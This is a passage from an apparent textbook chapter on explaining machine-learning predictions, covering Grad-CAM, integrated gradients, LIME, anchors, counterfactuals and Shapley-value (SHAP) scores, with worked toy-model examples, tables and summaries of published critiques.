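How well a method works on one network only weakly predicts how well it works on another. Nishankar and colleagues used the box test to rank the methods on each network, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The networks had between 9 and 88 million parameters, which is small for 2026. Because they differed in size as well as design, size may explain some of the differences between the rankings.

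### Which region, and what in it

Even a heatmap that marks exactly the right region doesn't show what the network uses there. If it covers a dog's head, the network may have relied on the shape of the ears or the texture or colour of the fur. Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds the grids together, because a cell looks equally bright whether its number came from a filter for fur or a filter for ears.

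Integrated gradients has the same limitation. With a baseline of (0, 0), it assigns each feature of the toy model a credit of 1 at the point (2, 1). It assigns the same credits for a different model, 0.5x₁ + x₂, which also outputs 2 at that point. The attributions are correct for both models. But if x₁ falls to 0, the toy model's output drops to 0 and the other model's drops only to 1. Someone who had seen only the attributions could not have predicted this difference.

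The randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the network, and the comparisons with outlines check whether it marks the right place, so neither can detect this problem. Finding out what the network uses takes another experiment, such as changing the colour of the fur and running the network again.

A heatmap can still help researchers decide where to investigate. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. This seemed odd, so the researchers examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

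## Local explanations: approximating one prediction, from 2016

Integrated gradients can give two models the same attributions at a point even though the models respond differently when a feature changes. The methods in this section instead describe how a model's output changes near one input. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be simple in a small neighbourhood, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. The results depend heavily on the neighbourhood's size and which inputs it contains.

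### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a model has classified a product review as positive. LIME explains this in four steps:

1. Perturb the review: make thousands of copies, each with some of the words deleted at random.
2. Query the model: run it on every copy and record its outputs.
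3. Weight the copies, so that those closest to the original count most.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few words.

The weights of this linear model are the explanation. The word "excellent" might have a weight of 0.3 and "boring" a weight of −0.2. For a photo, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

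L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = sum over all samples z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the original model, and z′ lists which words or patches remain in the sample z. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words.

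In one example from the LIME paper, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this fault, because the held-out posts had the same pattern.

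They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. Of 27 people who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they had also seen the explanations, only 3 did. This was an easy test, since snow is hard to miss and the classifier used little else.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

LIME's linear formula does not show how far from the original case it holds. In 2018, the same three researchers proposed anchors, which are if-then rules with a stated scope. For inputs that meet an anchor's conditions, the model almost always makes the same decision as in the original case, whatever the values of the other features. The anchor's precision is the share of these inputs that get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. A good anchor has high precision, such as 95%, and as much coverage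 as possible.

A rule's precision depends on how the method fills in the other features. Suppose the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, approves a case if its output is above 1, so it approves (2, 1). The rule "x₁ is above 1.5" covers 6.7% of real cases, and the model approves 99% of them. But if the method fills in x₂ while ignoring x₁, the model approves only 30%, because most of the resulting inputs are off-data points. Adding the condition "x₂ is above 0.7" raises the precision to 100% either way, since 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. The longer rule still covers 6.5% of real cases, so the extra condition changes little on real data.

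A counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision. For Jane's loan model, it was the same applicant without the missed payment. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on it, so it avoids the unknown errors of a surrogate. But it describes only one alternative, and which input is "nearest" depends on how one weighs, for example, a year of age against a thousand pounds of income.

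For the toy model at (2, 1), the nearest rejected input is about (1.87, 0.54), which is 0.48 away. This is an unusual combination, because real cases with that x₁ have an average x₂ of 1.68. The point (1, 1) is about twice as far away but much more typical of the data, so it may be more useful to an applicant who wants a realistic goal.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The point (2, 1) also shows how LIME's choice of neighbourhood affects its answer. The toy model's true slopes there are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Suppose we draw many samples in which x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and weight each sample by exp(−distance²/(2v)), where distance is measured from (2, 1) and v is the kernel's variance.

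The samples are centred at (0, 0) and the weights at (2, 1), so the weighted samples are centred between the two. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a formula for this centre, which here is (2/(1 + v), 1/(1 + v)). The toy model's slope on x₁ equals x₂ at every point, so the fitted slope on x₁ is the weighted average of x₂, which is 1/(1 + v).

| Kernel variance v | Slope on x₁ (true value 1) | Slope on x₂ (true value 2) | Surrogate's output at (2, 1) (true value 2) | R-squared on the weighted samples |
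|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

With a wide kernel, the surrogate approximates the model around the average case instead of the case being explained. The ratio between the slopes is right at every width, so a user can still tell which feature matters more, but not what a change in x₁ would do. For this model, drawing the samples around (2, 1) would give the true slopes at every width.

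Drawing realistic samples does not solve the problem. If the samples have the real correlation of 0.9 and v is 1, the fitted slopes are 0.94 and 1.03. The slope on x₁ is now almost right, but the two features look about equally influential when x₂ has twice the effect.

The standard version of LIME for tabular data is more complicated because it replaces numbers with ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default settings. LIME divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases, picks a bin at random for each feature, and draws a value from that bin. It picks the bins independently, so the samples don't preserve any correlations between features. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each feature's value is in the same bin as in the original case, and the distance between two inputs depends on how many of their bins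 differ.

These defaults are not very local. With the width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a sample that differs from the original case in every bin still gets a weight of 0.51, whatever the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives a slightly narrower default, which lowers that weight to 0.41 under the same formula.

Explanations also depend only on which bins the feature values fall in. In the toy model, the top bin starts at about 0.67 for both features, so (2, 1) and (1, 2) get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. By symmetry, both features get the same weight, although the true slopes are 1 and 2 at the first point and 2 and 1 at the second. Equal weights may fairly describe the effect of the bins, but they don't measure slopes. If x₂ drops from 0.68 to 0.67, it enters a new bin, and the explanation can change abruptly.

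Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the choice of width can even make LIME miss a feature that the model uses. They used a version of LIME with bins and ordinary distances to explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores eight other features. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two features have equally strong effects. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero.

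This happens because a coefficient compares the model's average output inside the bin with its average outside. If x₂ is in one of the middle bins, the outside samples include both higher and lower values, and at a certain width these balance exactly. The eight ignored features correctly got coefficients of about zero. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not attach much importance to the size of a coefficient. They could not offer a principled way to choose the width.

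### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the method to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their closeness to the case, but *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies sampling as the main source of instability.

More samples reduce the noise, but the number needed to guarantee a stable answer can be enormous. A bound on that number in *GLIME* (2023) includes the factor 2⁴ᵈ, where d is the number of features. This factor alone is about a trillion for ten features, and narrow kernels increase the bound further. In practice, far fewer samples often work. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, repeated LIME on eight datasets and measured how closely the explanations pointed in the same direction, with 1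 as a perfect match. Ordinary linear LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight.

Using real training cases instead of random samples eliminates this source of variation. *OptiLIME* warns, however, that the surrogate may then fit badly where there are few training cases. In the comparison by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, one such variant, DLIME, was perfectly stable but fitted the model better than ordinary LIME on only four of the eight datasets.

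A different kind of instability appears when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched near each input for the point that maximises

(distance between the two explanations) / (distance between the two inputs).

LIME's explanations hardly varied between neighbouring points for a linear classifier, but they varied considerably for a two-layer neural network. The researchers then added faint noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations changed dramatically. Minor changes to the input affected the explanations from every method they tested, LIME's most of all. Two nearly identical photos of a dog, with predicted probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, had very different gradient maps.

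Some of LIME's high ratios may come from random sampling. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and their explanations differ by 0.05 through chance alone, the ratio is 5. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model itself is not. They suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone who wants to learn about the world needs the stable part.

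A low ratio can also be a bad sign. In the toy model, the true slopes at a point are (x₂, x₁), so they change by as much as the input does, and a perfect explanation has a ratio of 1. The slopes in the table above are too small by a factor of 1 + v, so their ratio is 1/(1 + v). With v = 9, the slopes are ten times too small, which makes the explanation look ten times as stable as a perfect one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a version of LIME without bins, the upper limit on this ratio doubles when the width of the neighbourhood halves. Users therefore often have to give up some stability to get an explanation that is really local.

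Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compared random variation with changes in the neighbourhood itself. He trained random forests on US census data to classify people by income, and explained 250 predictions with LIME's fitting procedure. The reference explanation used samples from the 150 most similar people in the training data. He then changed only the way of drawing samples:

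| Samples | Cases in which the top feature changed | Squared error on 50 similar real people | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same 150 people | 8% | 0.0064 | 4% |
| Same people, each feature shuffled separately | 20% | 0.0066 | 5% |
| LIME's own sampling | 90% | 0.0172 | 36% |

The 8% is the effect of chance, while the 90% mostly reflects LIME's own sampling, which draws on statistics for the whole training set and so covers a much wider range of people. That sampling differs from the reference in several ways, and Burger does not claim to know which matters most.

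In the second row, shuffling changed the top feature in a fifth of cases but left the error almost the same. Explanations that fit the model about equally well can therefore differ on which feature matters most, so a good fit isn't enough to show which one is right.

Burger also tested two simpler ways of generating samples on five census features. Both added random noise to a real person's data, and about 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Many people have no capital gains, so symmetrical noise makes the figure negative half the time. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. LIME's own sampling produced only 0.2% impossible values in the experiment above, but that experiment did not include capital gains or losses.

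All of this assumes nobody is trying to mislead the user. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a biased model can be made to look harmless in explanations from LIME and similar methods.

### How well the simple model fits

A stable explanation can still describe the model poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested explanations of a neural network with four hidden layers, measuring fit as the R-squared between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on perturbed inputs. Linear LIME was almost perfectly stable, but its R-squared ranged from 0.24 for images of digits to 0.89 for the progression of diabetes. On California house prices, its stability was 0.999 and its R-squared only 0.30.

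They also varied the size of the network. Linear LIME fit less well as they added layers, and with three or more hidden layers its R-squared was often below 0.2. The decline is plausible because a deeper network's output can bend more within the same neighbourhood. The exact threshold is less certain, since the network in the main comparison had four hidden layers and all eight of its linear scores were at least 0.24.

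Their remedy is to replace the linear formula with a neural decision tree, which is a decision tree with gradual instead of sharp splits.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate, R-squared | Neural decision tree, R-squared | Linear surrogate, stability | Neural decision tree, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
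| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on every dataset except Ames house prices, seven of the eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that lower stability may help, because more varied explanations increase the chance of finding a very faithful one. This is little help to a user who runs the method once. They also say that the trees remain readable, but did not test this on readers. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports a similar gain from another non-linear surrogate, with lower errors than LIME on all its datasets.

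An average over the neighbourhood can also hide a bad fit at the place that matters. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. Around each point he drew 3,000 samples and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions. He then compared the two models' probabilities on new samples:

| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Mean squared difference |
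|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78% | 0.044 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 |

The error near the explained point was twice the average because most samples were far away and dominated both the fit and the score. Burger also calculated a skill score, which works like R-squared and averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the explained points.

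These surrogates were not LIME explanations, and LIME with a narrow kernel might do better, because Burger did not give nearby samples extra weight and his samples had a standard deviation of 1 in a dataset only about three units wide. Points on the boundary between two classes are also the hardest to approximate, but a small change there would alter the decision, and people are especially likely to want an explanation for such cases. The remedy, which takes little work, is to measure the error separately for samples close to the case and report it with the explanation.

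### From single cases to the whole model

Even a perfect local explanation can give a misleading picture of the whole model. The toy model's slopes are (1, 1) at the point (1, 1), so raising either feature raises the output. At (−1, −1) the slopes are (−1, −1), and raising either feature lowers it. Someone who generalized from the first explanation would be wrong about half of all cases. Averaging the slopes over the dataset does not help, because positive and negative slopes cancel to zero for both features, just as opposite effects cancelled in the flat partial dependence plot.

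Ribeiro and colleagues proposed **showing a few representative cases** as a solution. Their procedure gives every feature an importance based on its weights across all explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most important features not yet covered. In their simulations, cases picked this way were much better than random ones at revealing which of two classifiers would do better on new data, especially when the user saw only a few.

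However, the procedure ignores the signs of the weights. After it has picked (1, 1) from the toy model, both features are covered, so it would treat the opposite explanation, (−1, −1), as a duplicate.

Keeping a few local models avoids this. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with several hundred local models and tests each one on all the cases, not only the one it came from. It then picks a small set that gives as many cases as possible at least one accurate model, keeps the average error low, or balances the two goals. Its step-by-step search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. On twelve datasets, about five local models often matched the accuracy of the full set of 500.

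This works well for the toy model. The local models at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. Using whichever of the two fits each real case better gives an R-squared of about 0.80, compared with 0 for the best single linear model.

The two formulas are useful only with a rule for choosing between them, such as the sign of x₁ + x₂, and the method does not look for one. Seppäläinen and colleagues call this its main limitation. They assign each new case to the model used for the most similar training case, but that model can fit the new case poorly. On the same census data that Burger used, a single linear model had a lower average error on new cases than even the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of cases.

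**Explaining regions** is a compromise between explaining single cases and explaining the whole model. Amoukou and Brunel (*Regional Explanations*, 2026) train one model with all the features and others that each leave out one feature. For every case, they measure how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. They then group cases with similar results and give each case its group's average importance scores.

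They tested this on models with a known structure and independent features. The simplest model returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is at most 0, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For each case, they set x₆ aside and checked whether a method gave its two highest scores to the two features in the formula that applied. LIME found 53% of these features, compared with the 40% expected from picking two of the remaining five at random. The regional method found 97%. On two harder models, LIME found 43% and 44%, and the regional method found 86% and 67%.

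LIME's result looks poor compared with the original tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, where it found over 90% of the truly important words. Those tests used sparse text classifiers, and LIME made its samples by deleting words from the review being explained. Here, a wide neighbourhood includes cases on both sides of x₆ = 0, so the linear surrogate mixes the two formulas.

The regional method also had an advantage because each test model consists of separate regions, which the method is designed to find. It never runs the original model on new inputs, and its scores come from retrained models, so the objection to leaving a feature out and retraining applies to it too.

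Amoukou and Brunel give a counterexample to their own method. If the model returns x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, the importance scores are the same on both sides of zero, because they are squared errors and have no sign. They propose adding the signed difference between the prediction with a feature and the prediction without it. This fixes their example but not the toy model. At both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the output is 1 and the best prediction without x₁ is 0.9, so the signed differences are also identical. Grouping cases by local slope would separate the two points.

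## Feature importance: Shapley values, from 2017

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) appeared a year after LIME. It scores each feature of a loan application so that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output. LIME's weights come from a formula fitted to nearby inputs and need not add up to the prediction. SHAP gets its scores from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

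### Shapley's rule

Suppose Anna would earn £60 alone, Ben would earn £20 alone, and together they earn £100. If Anna starts and Ben joins her, she brings in £60 and he adds £40. If Ben starts, he brings in £20 and she adds £80. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add across all possible orders, which is £70 for Anna and £30 for Ben.

For M players, let v(S) be what the group S earns by itself. The Shapley value of player i is

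φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of w(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and w(S) is the share of all orders in which exactly those players come before i. No other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to what everyone earns together.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
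- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in the two games.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features of a single case as the players in a game. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. It equals the overall average when no features are known and the model's prediction for that case when all of them are.

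Lundberg and Lee state the conditions a little differently. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features. They show that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only Shapley values meet all their conditions.

This proof determines how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen v, which defines what the model outputs when features are absent. Similarly, the theorems about integrated gradients apply only after someone has chosen a baseline.

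### Estimating the scores

Each feature can be in a group or out of it, so M features form 2ᴹ groups. That is about a million groups for 20 features and a billion for 30, and each group can need many runs of the model. KernelSHAP, from the same article, replaces the long sum with a regression:

1. Pick a sample of groups.
2. For each group, keep the case's own values for the features in it, fill in the others from the data, and average the model's outputs.
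3. Fit a linear formula to these averages, with one coefficient per feature. Force it to match the overall average when no features are present and the prediction when all are.

KernelSHAP fits a linear regression on groups of features and uses the coefficients as the feature scores. A group with s of the M features has the weight (M − 1) / (C × s × (M − s)), where C is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a group of five has a weight of 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the groups with these weights returns the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP is therefore a form of LIME in which a theorem determines the weights, instead of a user's choice of kernel width.

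TreeSHAP, a later method, calculates exact scores for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. Whether a case reaches a leaf depends only on the questions along the path to it. The algorithm can therefore go through the leaves and count how many groups of each size lead to each one, so the work grows with the number of leaves and the depth of the tree instead of with 2ᴹ. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that even exact scores can be uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

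TreeSHAP comes in two versions. When a tree splits on an absent feature, one version follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each. The other fills in the feature's value from a set of background cases. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the branch-weighting version as a kind of conditional averaging, but this is only loosely true, because a tree that never splits on x₂ gives it a score of 0, however closely x₂ is correlated with the features the tree does use.

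### What the model receives when a feature is absent

Most models cannot run with a value missing, so absent features need substitute values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) with conditional averaging, but plausible values are hard to generate, so they offer two shortcuts. If the features are independent, marginal averaging gives the same result. If the model is also linear, a single run with every absent feature set to its mean is enough.

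The toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, meets neither assumption. At (2, 1) it outputs 2, which is 1.1 above its average of 0.9, and the definition and the two shortcuts give three different explanations:

| How absent features are filled in | v with no features | v with x₁ only | v with x₂ only | v with both | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional averaging | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
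| Marginal averaging | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mean values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With marginal averaging, adding x₁ first lowers the average output from 0.9 to 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 2. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.9 and 2, which is 0.55. The calculation for x₂ is identical.

With conditional averaging, adding x₁ first raises the average output from 0.9 to 3.6, and adding it second raises the output from 0.9 to 2. The score for x₁ is the average of these increases, 2.7 and 1.1, which is 1.9. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output from 3.6 to 2, so the score for x₂ is −0.8. The score is negative because x₂ averages 1.8 when x₁ is 2, and here it is only 1. But the score is a poor guide to how the model responds to x₂, because raising x₂ from 1 would raise the output.

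For the even simpler model f = x₁, with the same correlation of 0.9, marginal averaging at the point (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Conditional averaging gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, so x₂ gets nearly half the credit even though the model never uses it.

### The dispute over the right average

In 2019, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland extended KernelSHAP to estimate conditional averages. They argued that marginal averaging can make the scores very misleading because it evaluates the model at points outside the data.

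The second model from the discussion of partial dependence shows how far off marginal scores can be. It differs from the toy model only when the features are more than 1.5 apart, where it returns a constant, here 3. About half of the filled-in points are in that region, so its marginal scores at (2, 1) are about 1.30 and −0.20 instead of 0.55 each. Its conditional scores hardly change.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that marginal averaging is the right way to drop a feature, and that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is therefore better than the definition it approximates. They considered attempts to "improve" SHAP with conditional averages to be flawed.

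Their argument is causal. Changing the income entered into a loan model does not change the age entered, even if income and age are correlated among applicants. Setting some of a model's inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and marginal averaging also leaves it unchanged. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) accepts this reasoning and shows that conditional contributions mix direct and indirect effects. When f = x₁, the 0.45 that x₂ receives is entirely indirect, because it comes only from the information x₂ gives about x₁.

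*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include both of SHAP's creators, proposes choosing between marginal and conditional scores according to the purpose of the explanation. Marginal scores are true to the model because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they account for correlations between features.

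Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on a model that predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. As *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) recounts, they measured how effectively applicants could lower their predicted risk by using the scores to choose which features to set to the mean. The marginal scores worked better, and they called being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI".

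This test favours marginal scores because it sets one input to its mean while the others stay fixed, which is the kind of change that marginal averaging represents. A real applicant who earns more may also have more savings and less debt. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* objects that the verdict focuses on the model regardless of who needs the explanation.

It still makes sense to choose the version by purpose. As with permutation importance, an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race at all needs the marginal version, while one who suspects that postcode is a proxy for race may learn more from the conditional scores. But neither auditor can tell which version a chart shows if it is labelled only "SHAP values".

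### Objections to both kinds of score

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values do not work as a general measure of importance, whichever average one chooses. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

Duplicated features illustrate one of their mathematical objections. Suppose a model returns x₁ + x₃, where the two features are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each gets a Shapley value of 1. Now add a column x₂ that is an exact copy of x₁ and that the model ignores. With conditional averaging, x₁ and x₂ get 0.5 each, and x₃ becomes the most important feature even though the model has not changed. Marginal averaging avoids this problem but again evaluates the model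 on off-data points.

A list of scores also makes it look as if each feature contributes separately, which is untrue of many models. In the toy model at (2, 1), adding the marginal score of x₁ to the average of 0.9 gives 1.45, but the marginal average when only x₁ is known is 0. The formula that KernelSHAP fits is exact when all the features are present or all are absent, but it can be badly wrong when only some are present.

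Kumar and colleagues also found that Shapley explanations fall short of established accounts of what people expect from an explanation. A rejected applicant probably wants to know what would have led to approval, but a SHAP score compares the applicant with an average over many other inputs. Someone who lowered x₂ to raise the output, because its conditional score was −0.8, would reduce the output instead.

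### Credit for features that made no difference

The scores can be surprising even when features are independent and the choice of average makes no difference. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is at most 0, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. Suppose every feature has mean 0 and x₆ is above 0 half the time. In the case to be explained, x₆ is negative, x₁ is 0.5 and x₃ is 2.

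The model uses x₁ and not x₃ for this case. But x₃ comes before x₆ in half of all orders, and at that point there is still a 50% chance that the formula with x₃ applies. The score of x₃ is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The score of x₁ is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, so the unused feature scores higher.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) began a long series of articles on results like this. Under its strict definition, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. All other features are irrelevant.

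*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it returns 0. When all four features are 0, the values of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are enough to guarantee an output of 0, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has a SHAP score of 0.17, while the three relevant features score −0.12 each.

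The 2024 journal version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven for arts students from a city, four for arts students from elsewhere, and none for the rest. The prediction to be explained is for an honours student from a city who studies science. Every combination of features counts equally in the averages.

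| Feature of the student | Relevant? | SHAP score | SHAP score if 7 and 4 become 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| From a city | No | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies science | No | −0.5 | −0.22 |

Only her honours status matters to the prediction, but its score is 0. Changing the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme makes honours status the highest-scoring feature, even though the tree's predictions for all honours students stay the same.

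Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common such problems are. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and Marques-Silva and Huang's counts imply that these problems affect only 10% and 0.16% of inputs. The percentages are also for all possible functions, not for models trained on data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that examples of these problems exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

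### Do these examples refute SHAP?

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two possible criticisms of the early examples, which are that they might be rare and that they treat classes as numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) answers the second criticism with models that have numerical outputs, including one whose output changes continuously with its features.

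In the four-feature tree, x₁ plays no part in setting the prediction to 0, and changing it alone would not alter the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject another possible reply, that x₁ has a positive score because it pushes the output up, away from 0.

That is true, but a SHAP score measures how a feature's value affects the average output as other features vary. The tree returns 1 for 3/16 of all inputs, 6/16 of those where x₁ is 0, and none where x₁ is 1, so setting x₁ to 0 raises the average output. The value of x₁ also affects what happens when another feature changes, since switching x₂ to 1 would change the output to 1 only because x₁ is 0.

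Honours status scores 0 for a similar reason. If nothing else is known about the student, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If her subject is already known to be science, learning this raises the number from 0.5 to 1. Over all orders, the increases and decreases cancel out.

"Refutation" is therefore too strong a word if a score is meant to describe a feature's share of the difference from the average, but the examples do refute a common reading of the scores. A feature with a score of 0 may still have been important to the decision, and changing a feature with a large score might not have altered it.

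### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and Huang at first called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the problem to the choice of the function v, not to Shapley's rule. In their corrected version, v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user decides how large a difference counts as a change in the prediction.

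This works as its designers intended. In the four-feature tree, x₁ scores 0 and the other three each score one third. In the student example, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

But unlike the original scores, the corrected ones have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also ignore the size of an effect once it exceeds the user's threshold. With a small threshold, the toy model's features score 0.5 each at (2, 1), because neither value alone guarantees the output. In the model 100x₁ + x₂, the features also score 0.5 each if both can take any value, although x₁ has a hundred times the effect.

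For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long. A tool called nuSHAP therefore checks whether the guarantee holds in a sample of inputs, which doesn't prove that it holds for all of them. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an agreement score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a dataset on iris flowers to about 0 for images of handwritten digits.

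They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which does not fit the iris result. Low agreement also doesn't show that SHAP estimates its own scores badly, since the two tools measure different things. They still argue that researchers should recheck the most important conclusions in papers that rely on SHAP. This seems reasonable where a conclusion depends on a feature being irrelevant, but less so where SHAP only suggested something that other evidence then confirmed.

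### From single predictions to a global ranking

Many users rank a model's features by averaging the absolute values of each feature's SHAP scores over many cases. Unlike permutation importance, this ranking measures effects on the model's output, not on its accuracy. A feature can therefore rank high because the model has learned noise from it.

The average also hides how the effects are distributed. A feature that shifts one prediction in 50 by 5 points gets the same average, 0.1, as one that shifts every prediction by 0.1. In a medical model, the first might be a rare but decisive symptom. The average also omits the direction of the effects, because users have to drop the signs so that positive and negative scores don't cancel out. Chen and colleagues keep both the distribution and the direction by plotting one point per person, placed by the SHAP score and coloured by the feature's value.

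Interactions are harder to recover. In the toy model, the two marginal scores are equal to each other in every case, because each is half of x₁x₂ − 0.9. The features therefore tie in the ranking, as they would for the model x₁ + x₂, so the ranking does not show whether a model multiplies the features or adds them.

The treatment of absent features still matters after averaging over more cases. For f = x₁, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, the marginal ranking gives x₁ an average of 0.80 and x₂ an average of 0. The conditional ranking gives them 0.50 and 0.36, so x₂ looks almost three quarters as important as x₁, even though the model never uses it.

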